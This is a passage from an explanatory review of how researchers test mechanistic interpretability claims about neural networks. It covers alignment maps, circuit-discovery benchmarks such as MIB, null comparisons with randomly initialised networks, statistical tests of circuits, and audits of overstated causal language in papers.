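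A small example of such a map is the redescription that makes the single-step circuit for the hierarchical equality task count as the staged one. It sets B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = same(D₁, D₂), where D₂ is the finished answer, and can be reversed with D₂ = same(B₁, B₂). On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0. If we swap in B₁ = 0 from another input, the reversed map gives D₂ = same(0, 0) = 1, and the circuit answers 1, as the staged algorithm would. But it was the map, not the circuit, that compared B₁ with B₂ and wrote the result into D₂. No rotation could do this, because the same change in D₁ would have to raise D₂ in some runs and lower it in others.

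The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether one can be learned in practice. They began with three-layer networks, 16 neurons wide, on a version of the equality task in which each object is a list of four numbers. With rotations, the accuracy of the staged algorithm fell substantially in the third layer. That pattern had seemed to show where the network keeps the two intermediate answers, but with a powerful non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. In networks with random weights, the most complex maps still scored above 80 per cent on this yes-or-no task.

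One absurd algorithm did fail. It copies the first object to an intermediate variable and then computes the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, even though the theorem implies that a fitting map exists. The non-linear map could reach 99 per cent on a training set of 1,000 examples, but no more than 55 per cent on one of 1.28 million. The researchers concluded that their map was probably too small to represent the complicated function that the proof requires. Training can therefore fail to find a map that exists in theory, but whether an algorithm passes the test should not depend on the size of the map.

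Sutter and colleagues also tested a simple algorithm for identifying indirect objects on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A, and it uses this to choose the name. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learn the task, yet with a non-linear map, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. This is possible because the score counts only the answers after a swap, and the map can put the right name into the activations during the swap.

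They also followed the largest model through its training. The model began to master the task at about step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores from the start of training. Simpler non-linear maps reached such scores only later. Rotations scored nearly perfectly only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance.

### Restricting the map

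The obvious response is to restrict the maps to rotations. The score is then informative, because a rotation cannot by itself compare two variables or look up a name. In the Pythia experiment, rotations distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, but the most powerful maps did not.

This response assumes that the network encodes the algorithm's variables linearly. There is evidence for linear encoding in particular cases, such as grammatical number, but also against it as a general rule. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks whose "onion" representations a linear method cannot separate, and they decline to build linearity into the theory. They treat the right way to divide a network into parts as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. This view is hard to reconcile with the theorem of Sutter and colleagues unless one first limits the maps, because experiments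 cannot refute any algorithm when the maps are unrestricted.

Linear maps can also give misleadingly high scores. In the Pythia experiment, a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the rotation had learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which distributed alignment search scored above chance on random networks. Researchers who use this method should therefore also report the score for an untrained copy of the network.

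The debate repeats the one about powerful probes, and other researchers have adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks from probes to learned interventions. Sutter and colleagues consider the choice between simplicity and accuracy unresolved for both probes and alignment maps. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

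### Testing on unfamiliar inputs

A map that itself computes the algorithm on the training examples may fail on other examples. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting because it requires complete information about the network and its activations. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low.

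The near-perfect scores on untrained models also came from held-out examples, but those examples used the same names in new combinations. New names were a harder test because a map that had only learned to produce "Kristi" or "Juana" could not produce a name it had never seen. An algorithm that the network really follows should carry over to such cases. Huang and colleagues used variables inside language models to predict behaviour on altered versions of a task. For the same reason, their results are better evidence than a high score on the original version.

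A failure on new inputs is harder to interpret, because the network may not follow the algorithm, or it may follow the algorithm while the fitted map captures only part of how the network encodes the variable.

New inputs can't always distinguish between rival algorithms either. Exclusive or has only four input combinations, and the 159 perfect matches that Méloux and colleagues found held for all four. In the adding network that copies its inputs, the algorithms with S and T each match the results of every swap they describe, whatever the numbers.

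### Accepting several explanations

Having two explanations does no harm for some purposes. Someone who wants to predict or control the adding network can use either S or T, each of which correctly describes a different set of interventions. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. They suggest that researchers who take this view should state what they want from an explanation, since claiming to have found the one algorithm a network uses is a stronger claim than having found a useful description.

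Those who want a single explanation need further criteria. Méloux and colleagues argue that preferring the simplest is not enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and give a causal reason for each part it leaves out. In the adding network, this would count against an explanation that covers only S and omits what the copies of a and b do separately. They also recommend testing an explanation by several standards.

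Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test only whether two models use the same algorithm, without specifying what it is. They define two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two models, they create variants of the first by altering parts that its circuit for the task does not need, so the variants should still follow the same algorithm. They then check whether each variant's activations are closer to those of its parent or to those of the second model, allowing for linear transformations, and repeat the test with the models' roles swapped. If the two models share an algorithm, the variants should be closer to the other model about as often as to their parent. Their congruity score is 1 in that case and 0 if the variants are always closer to their parent.

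Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, four by sorting the list and two by counting. For each algorithm, they generated 100 transformers of different designs. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. They then compared models on the indirect object task, for which earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between the two. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and they could not explain why.

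If the method proves reliable, a researcher could study a small model and apply the result to a large one that works in the same way. But the method still has the earlier difficulties. It uses a circuit to decide which parts are safe to alter, and circuits are not unique. It also compares activations using linear transformations, so it could miss that two models encode the same variables if they do so in differently curved ways. Sun and Toneva hold that a successful alignment with an algorithm is necessary but not sufficient for the network to implement it.

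### Whether causal evidence is enough

Many researchers adopted interchange interventions because probes could not show whether a network uses the information they find. The interventions show that the output depends on the swapped activations. But once a researcher fits an alignment map, a perfect score is evidence about the network and the map together. To attribute the algorithm to the network alone, researchers must make an assumption about how the network encodes information. The same experiment cannot establish that assumption, because without it almost any algorithm would have passed. Even if only interventions can reveal an algorithm, the assumption needs other evidence, such as how activations are arranged when the network runs normally, results from untrained networks, or results on inputs unlike those used to fit the map.

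Claims that involve no fitted map are less exposed to this problem. If a researcher replaces the output of one attention head and the model changes "are" to "is", no learned transformation could have produced the result. This supports the claim that the verb depends on the head, which is much weaker than a claim about the algorithm for agreement. The problem also does little to weaken negative results when the map is simple. If a thorough search finds no rotation of a layer's activations that makes the network behave as an algorithm predicts, then that layer does not hold the algorithm's variable in a linear subspace of the size tested.

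## Stronger tests of mechanistic claims

### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers usually can't check a circuit or direction they find in a language model against the true mechanism, because nobody knows it. But they can test the method they used on a network whose mechanism they chose. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the role of every component follows from the program. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) instead contains networks trained to implement a chosen circuit.

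To test a method for finding circuits, researchers use it to score the importance of each connection in such a network, then compare the scores with the known circuit. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one outside it.

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a network in the style of InterpBench to identify indirect objects by a known circuit. They scored methods on how well they ranked the circuit's connections above the others, where a random ranking should get about 0.5. Attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate, scored 0.73, and a version with integrated gradients scored highest, at 0.81. Information flow routes, which involve no interventions, scored 0.71. Exact patching of each connection scored only 0.28, so it tended to rank the circuit's own connections below the others.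 Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples for it, because it is slow. All these scores come from a single network, on which even the random ranking happened to get 0.44, so a gap of a few hundredths means little.

A method that misses a planted circuit gives little reason to trust what it finds elsewhere. Finding the circuit is weaker evidence in the method's favor, because planted circuits perform simple tasks and a language model may contain redundancy that they lack. The planted circuit can also be the wrong standard for judging a method if its definition is based on a different kind of ablation from the one the method uses, as Miller and colleagues found with compiled networks.

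### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* describes the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which also covers ordinary models, whose true mechanisms are unknown. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The benchmark tests every method on the same contrasting inputs and with the same measures, whereas earlier circuit studies each used their own.

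In the circuit track, researchers use a method's ranking to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them. They patch everything outside each circuit with activations from the contrasting input and compute

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is how strongly the output favours the right answer over the answer to the contrasting input, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything patched. If m is 3 in the full model, −1 with everything patched and 2 in the circuit, f is 3/4.

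The circuit–model distance is the average of |1 − f| over all circuit sizes, so 0 is best. If f were 0 for circuits with less than a tenth of the connections and 1 for all larger circuits, the distance would be 0.1. A second measure, the performance ratio, averages f itself. It is higher when circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, for instance because they leave out heads like the negative name movers.

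| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

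Exact patching produced the best circuits in GPT-2 Small, but in Qwen-2.5 it did much worse than methods that only estimate its results. The small number of examples may again be the reason. Mueller and colleagues also point out that exact patching measures each connection separately, whereas the test removes many at once. Exact patching can therefore miss redundant causes like h₁ and h₃ in the three-unit network, which integrated gradients can detect. Missed redundancy cannot be the whole explanation, since plain attribution patching also beat exact patching in Qwen-2.5.

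Information flow routes came closer to the full model than random circuits did in eight of the eleven combinations of model and task, but never as close as attribution patching. Part of attribution patching's advantage comes from the way the benchmark tests circuits. In GPT-2 Small, its distance from the full model was 0.03 with contrasting inputs, which the test also uses, and 0.29 with average activations. On the network with the known circuit, where the score does not depend on how the rest of the network is ablated, average activations did slightly better than contrasting inputs (0.78 against 0.73).

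### Testing for a variable and for side effects

The benchmark's other track tests claims that some part of a model holds a particular variable. For example, one proposed algorithm for adding two-digit numbers has a variable for the carried one, which is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If a researcher replaces the supposed carry in the first sum with the one from the second, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is how often such swaps produce the predicted answer.

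Mueller and colleagues compared swapping several kinds of units. Distributed alignment search trains its own directions for the variable. For neurons (here, any single number in a vector) and for features from public sparse autoencoders, they trained a mask that selects which existing units to swap. The results below are for Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters, averaged over layers, with the best layer's result in parentheses.

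| Units swapped | Position of the right choice, colour questions (%) | Position of the right choice, science questions (%) | Continent of a city (%) | Carried one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directions | 77 (93) | 76 (88) | 75 (85) | 31 (35) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 63 (80) | 66 (71) | 33 (43) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 54 (70) | 64 (72) | 32 (44) |
| The whole vector | 44 (77) | 43 (74) | 48 (62) | 29 (35) |

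Autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons, and they did clearly worse on the multiple-choice tasks. Misleading feature descriptions may have hurt autoencoders in *AxBench*, but they cannot explain this result, because the mask selected features by the effects of swapping them. The trained directions' lead is less surprising, since only those directions were learned by training on the variable itself.

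For the carried one, the Gemma-2 scores are at chance, and Llama-3.1 averaged only 54 per cent even with trained directions. Perhaps these models add without carrying ones, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to do by combining rules of thumb. Mueller and colleagues also say the models might represent the carry non-linearly, in which case none of these methods could find it.

The column for continents comes from RAVEL, an earlier benchmark in which an intervention must change one attribute of a city and leave the others alone. Suppose a researcher replaces the part of Cairo's representation that supposedly holds its continent with the corresponding part of Tokyo's. The model should place Cairo in Asia but still give Arabic as its language. Half of the prompts test the attribute that should change, and half test one that should not.

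Because the prompts are balanced, an intervention that does nothing scores about 50 per cent by passing the second half. One that turns Cairo into Tokyo in every respect also scores about 50 per cent, by passing the first half, but it would have received a perfect score if only the changed answers had been counted. Against this baseline, the 75 per cent for continents is a substantial but partial success. For countries, the trained directions averaged only 57 per cent, with 67 per cent in the best layer.

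### The 2025 shared task

The benchmark became the basis of an open competition, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Three teams entered the circuit track. One averaged the rankings of several methods. Another recalculated each connection's effect using many resamples of the data and dropped connections whose effect changed sign between resamples.

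On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, both teams reduced the circuit–model distance from 0.03 to 0.02, which exact patching had already achieved. Averaging rankings made more difference to the performance ratio, which was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs and 2.30 for exact patching. But on colour questions in Llama-3.1, dropping unstable connections gave a larger distance (0.45) than plain attribution patching (0.09).

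Only one team entered the variable track, with two extensions of distributed alignment search that use non-linear functions during training. These raised the average RAVEL score in Llama-3.1 from 58 to 70 per cent for countries, and from 75 to 83 or 84 per cent for continents. The team tried only one of the extensions on the carried-one variable, where it made little difference (53 per cent against 54).

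Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods may find variables that the model does not contain, as Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies. A higher benchmark score does not show whether this happened, but testing the same methods on an untrained network would help to determine it.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with the standard methods of the time. Several points in its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had left out the correction for testing many points at once, to show what could happen without it.

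*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model, using random weights so that the model had learned nothing. Its input was 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled as positive or negative. The analysis tested whether these labels correlated with each layer's activations along their main directions of variation. Some correlations were significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

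If a researcher tests 200 directions that have nothing to do with sentiment, about ten will pass a significance threshold of 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, and few chance results pass the resulting threshold of 0.00025. But a probe also predicted sentiment from the random network better than chance on sentences it had not seen, and that result would remain after any such correction. The probe could presumably pick out words like "wonderful", because random layers still preserve differences between words.

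*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the entire analysis on randomised networks and comparing the results. Suppose a probe predicts whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural from a trained model's activations with 95 per cent accuracy, against a chance level of 50, and researchers repeat the procedure on 20 copies of the model with random weights. If no copy reaches 95 per cent, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. But if the copies typically reach 88 per cent, 38 of the 45 points above chance do not depend on training, so the result provides little evidence about what the model learned, even though it is statistically significant.

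Other comparisons test different explanations for a result. Researchers can randomise one layer instead of all of them to see whether that layer matters, or shuffle the labels to see how much a probe memorises. Randomly rotating a layer's activations preserves everything a linear probe can read but removes whatever is special about individual neurons. Several of these checks require no retraining and take little computation, even in large models.

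A network with random weights differs from a trained one in many ways, so comparing the two is a weak test of a mechanistic claim. Aswal and colleagues used closer comparisons in their study of latent reasoning. Earlier researchers had attributed the search-like pattern in Coconut's activations to the way the model feeds its latent thoughts back into itself. Aswal and colleagues trained a control on the same sequence of lessons but replaced the feedback with learned placeholder tokens. It showed the same pattern and solved 95.4 per cent of the graph puzzles, compared with Coconut's 98.0. Another control kept the feedback but shuffled the lessons. Its pattern was reversed, although its accuracy was still 96.0 per cent. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on the lessons than on the feedback, which a comparison with random weights could not have shown.

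### Statistical tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for whether a proposed circuit meets an ideal standard.

- Equivalence: on a randomly chosen input, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the other way round.
- Independence: once someone knocks out the circuit, the score of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's score.
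- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

They applied the tests to two compiled circuits and to four that earlier researchers had found in trained transformers. Of those four, one repeats text from earlier in the prompt (induction), one completes the documentation of computer code, one identifies indirect objects, and one chooses an end year later than a given start year.

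| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The indirect object circuit, which has a faithfulness of 87 per cent, failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove 20 per cent of the connections in two of the discovered circuits with little effect. They also ran a less demanding test, comparing the circuits with random ones, and concluded that the discovered circuits are far from random parts of the model.

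Each test assumes that the circuit is ideal unless the data contradict this, so a poor circuit can pass if too few inputs are tested. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences between the circuit's scores and the model's. A circuit that always scored 0.01 lower than the model would fail, while one that scored well above the model on half of the sentences and well below it on the other half would pass.

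### Predictions about new cases

A hypothesis may fit all the experiments that led to it and still fail the next one. In the three-unit network, for example, ablating the units one at a time suggests that none of them matters, but ablating h₁ and h₃ together shows that this is wrong. To test a claim by prediction, researchers write down what they expect from a new experiment and which results would count against the claim, then run the experiment.

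The new case may be a new prompt. The 2025 benchmark has a private test set for the indirect-object task, with names and objects that do not occur in the public data. Developers never see this set, so they cannot adjust their methods to it. This is a fairly mild test, since only the words change. Prompts with different constructions, such as subjects with relative clauses, are a harder test.

Testing a claim with a new kind of intervention may reveal more than testing it on more prompts. For example, if two directions represent separate properties, adding both should produce both effects without interference. Joshi and colleagues note that such combinations only sometimes work. Task vectors, which are changes to a model's weights that teach it a task, can often be added together, but edits to stored facts do not combine in this way. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether anyone can predict,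 before making an edit, which prompts it will generalize to.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a mathematical reason for varying the interventions. Adding questions to a study can shrink the set of explanations of a given type that answer every question correctly, but can never enlarge it. More questions help when several mechanisms in a network could each produce the behaviour. When the type of explanation is too flexible, as with powerful probes, restricting it also helps. Researchers should then report the restriction as an assumption, since it does not come from the data.

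### Validating a result and identifying its cause

Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, distinguish validation from identification. Validation shows that a result holds by some measure, such as the size of a patching effect, while identification shows why that result points to the proposed mechanism rather than another.

Anyone can check the 46.7 per cent effect that Makelov and colleagues found among GPT-2 Small's neurons by repeating the experiment. But the effect shows that the neurons are part of the normal mechanism only if we assume that the patch did not work through a dormant pathway, and a larger effect would not have made that assumption more likely to be true.

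Treating sparse autoencoder features as the units of a model's computation requires assuming that a different autoencoder would have found the same features. Lin and Liu cite evidence against this from Leask and colleagues (2025), who trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the larger autoencoder's features were missing from the smaller one.

To see whether researchers state such assumptions, Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. No paper had a section on them, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation measure as support for a causal claim without separating the two questions, and three more did so with caveats. None included a test that could have refuted its assumptions, though three tested how sensitive their results were.

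The ten papers were a small, hand-picked sample, and one person coded them. In a second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers using only their titles, abstracts and publication details. They counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted validation for identification, depending on how their disagreements are resolved. Their agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was 0.43 on this question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu say their most robust finding is that none of the 30 papers has a dedicated section on assumptions. But abstracts can't show this, because such a section would be in the main text.

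Joshi and colleagues ran a larger pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers. They placed each claim on Pearl's ladder twice, once by the method behind it and once by its wording. "Correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. In 53.5 per cent of the claims (95% confidence interval 44 to 63), the wording was on a higher rung than the method. The rate was nearly the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so limited space does not explain the mismatch.

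Language models did most of the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original classifications, and six other models repeated them. All seven agreed on which rung the wording implied for only 34.4 per cent of the claims, and agreement on this question fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The rules also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit", the share of claims judged overstated fell to 47.0 per cent. They ask readers not to cite this share as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

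Most gaps were a single rung, typically because a paper described a patching result in counterfactual language. Someone who thinks an exact rerun of a network already answers counterfactual questions would not count all of these as overstatements. The 12.4 per cent of claims with a two-rung gap are harder to defend because they rest on observation alone, though some authors may have written "encodes" when they meant only that a probe could read the property.

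### One claim taken through the tests

Suppose researchers use a probe to find a direction in a language model, and they want to claim that this direction encodes plural subjects. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, that supports the weaker claim that whether a subject is singular or plural can be read from the direction.

They first try their procedure on a small network built to store the subject's number along a known direction. If the procedure recovers that direction, they can write "our method can find a direction that a network uses for number", which is not yet a claim about the language model. If it fails, they have no good reason to interpret its results on the language model, whether positive or negative.

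Next, the researchers run interchange interventions. They record the position along the direction when the language model is given "The key to the cabinet", then set it to that value when the model is given "The keys to the cabinet". If this usually changes "are" to "is" in such pairs, they can claim that changing the position along this direction changes the verb in these sentences.

RAVEL also requires the researchers to check what should stay the same. The swap should not change the tense of the verb or make the model write about doors. They should also try a swap from "The keys to the cabinets", where only the noun nearer the verb is different, and the verb should not change. If these checks pass, they may write "the direction carries the number of the subject, separately from the other properties we tested". If the verb agrees with the nearer noun instead, they have to drop the word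 "subject".

As a null comparison, the researchers repeat the search in 20 copies of the model with random weights, where the swaps should have much less effect. If they do, the researchers can claim that the direction's effect depends on what the model learned in training. If the swaps work as well in the random copies, the effect reflects the search more than the model, and the researchers should not strengthen their claim.

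They then predict what will happen with new nouns, in longer constructions and in ordinary text. They also predict that removing the direction from otherwise unaltered runs will make "are" less probable after plural subjects, which tests whether the model normally relies on it. If the predictions hold except in relative clauses, they can claim that "the model uses this direction to choose the verb, except in relative clauses". If only the prediction about removal fails, "can influence the verb" is safer than "uses", because another component may be compensating.

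An unrelated direction might still pass the same tests. If a further search finds one, the researchers should write "a direction" and report both. If it finds none, they can write "the only direction we found in this layer". To write "the direction", they would also need an argument that no other exists. They can use "encodes" if they define it, for example as "the model stores the subject's number along this direction and uses it to choose the verb". With the definition, they should list the sentences they tested and state their assumption that a single straight direction is enough to represent number in that layer.
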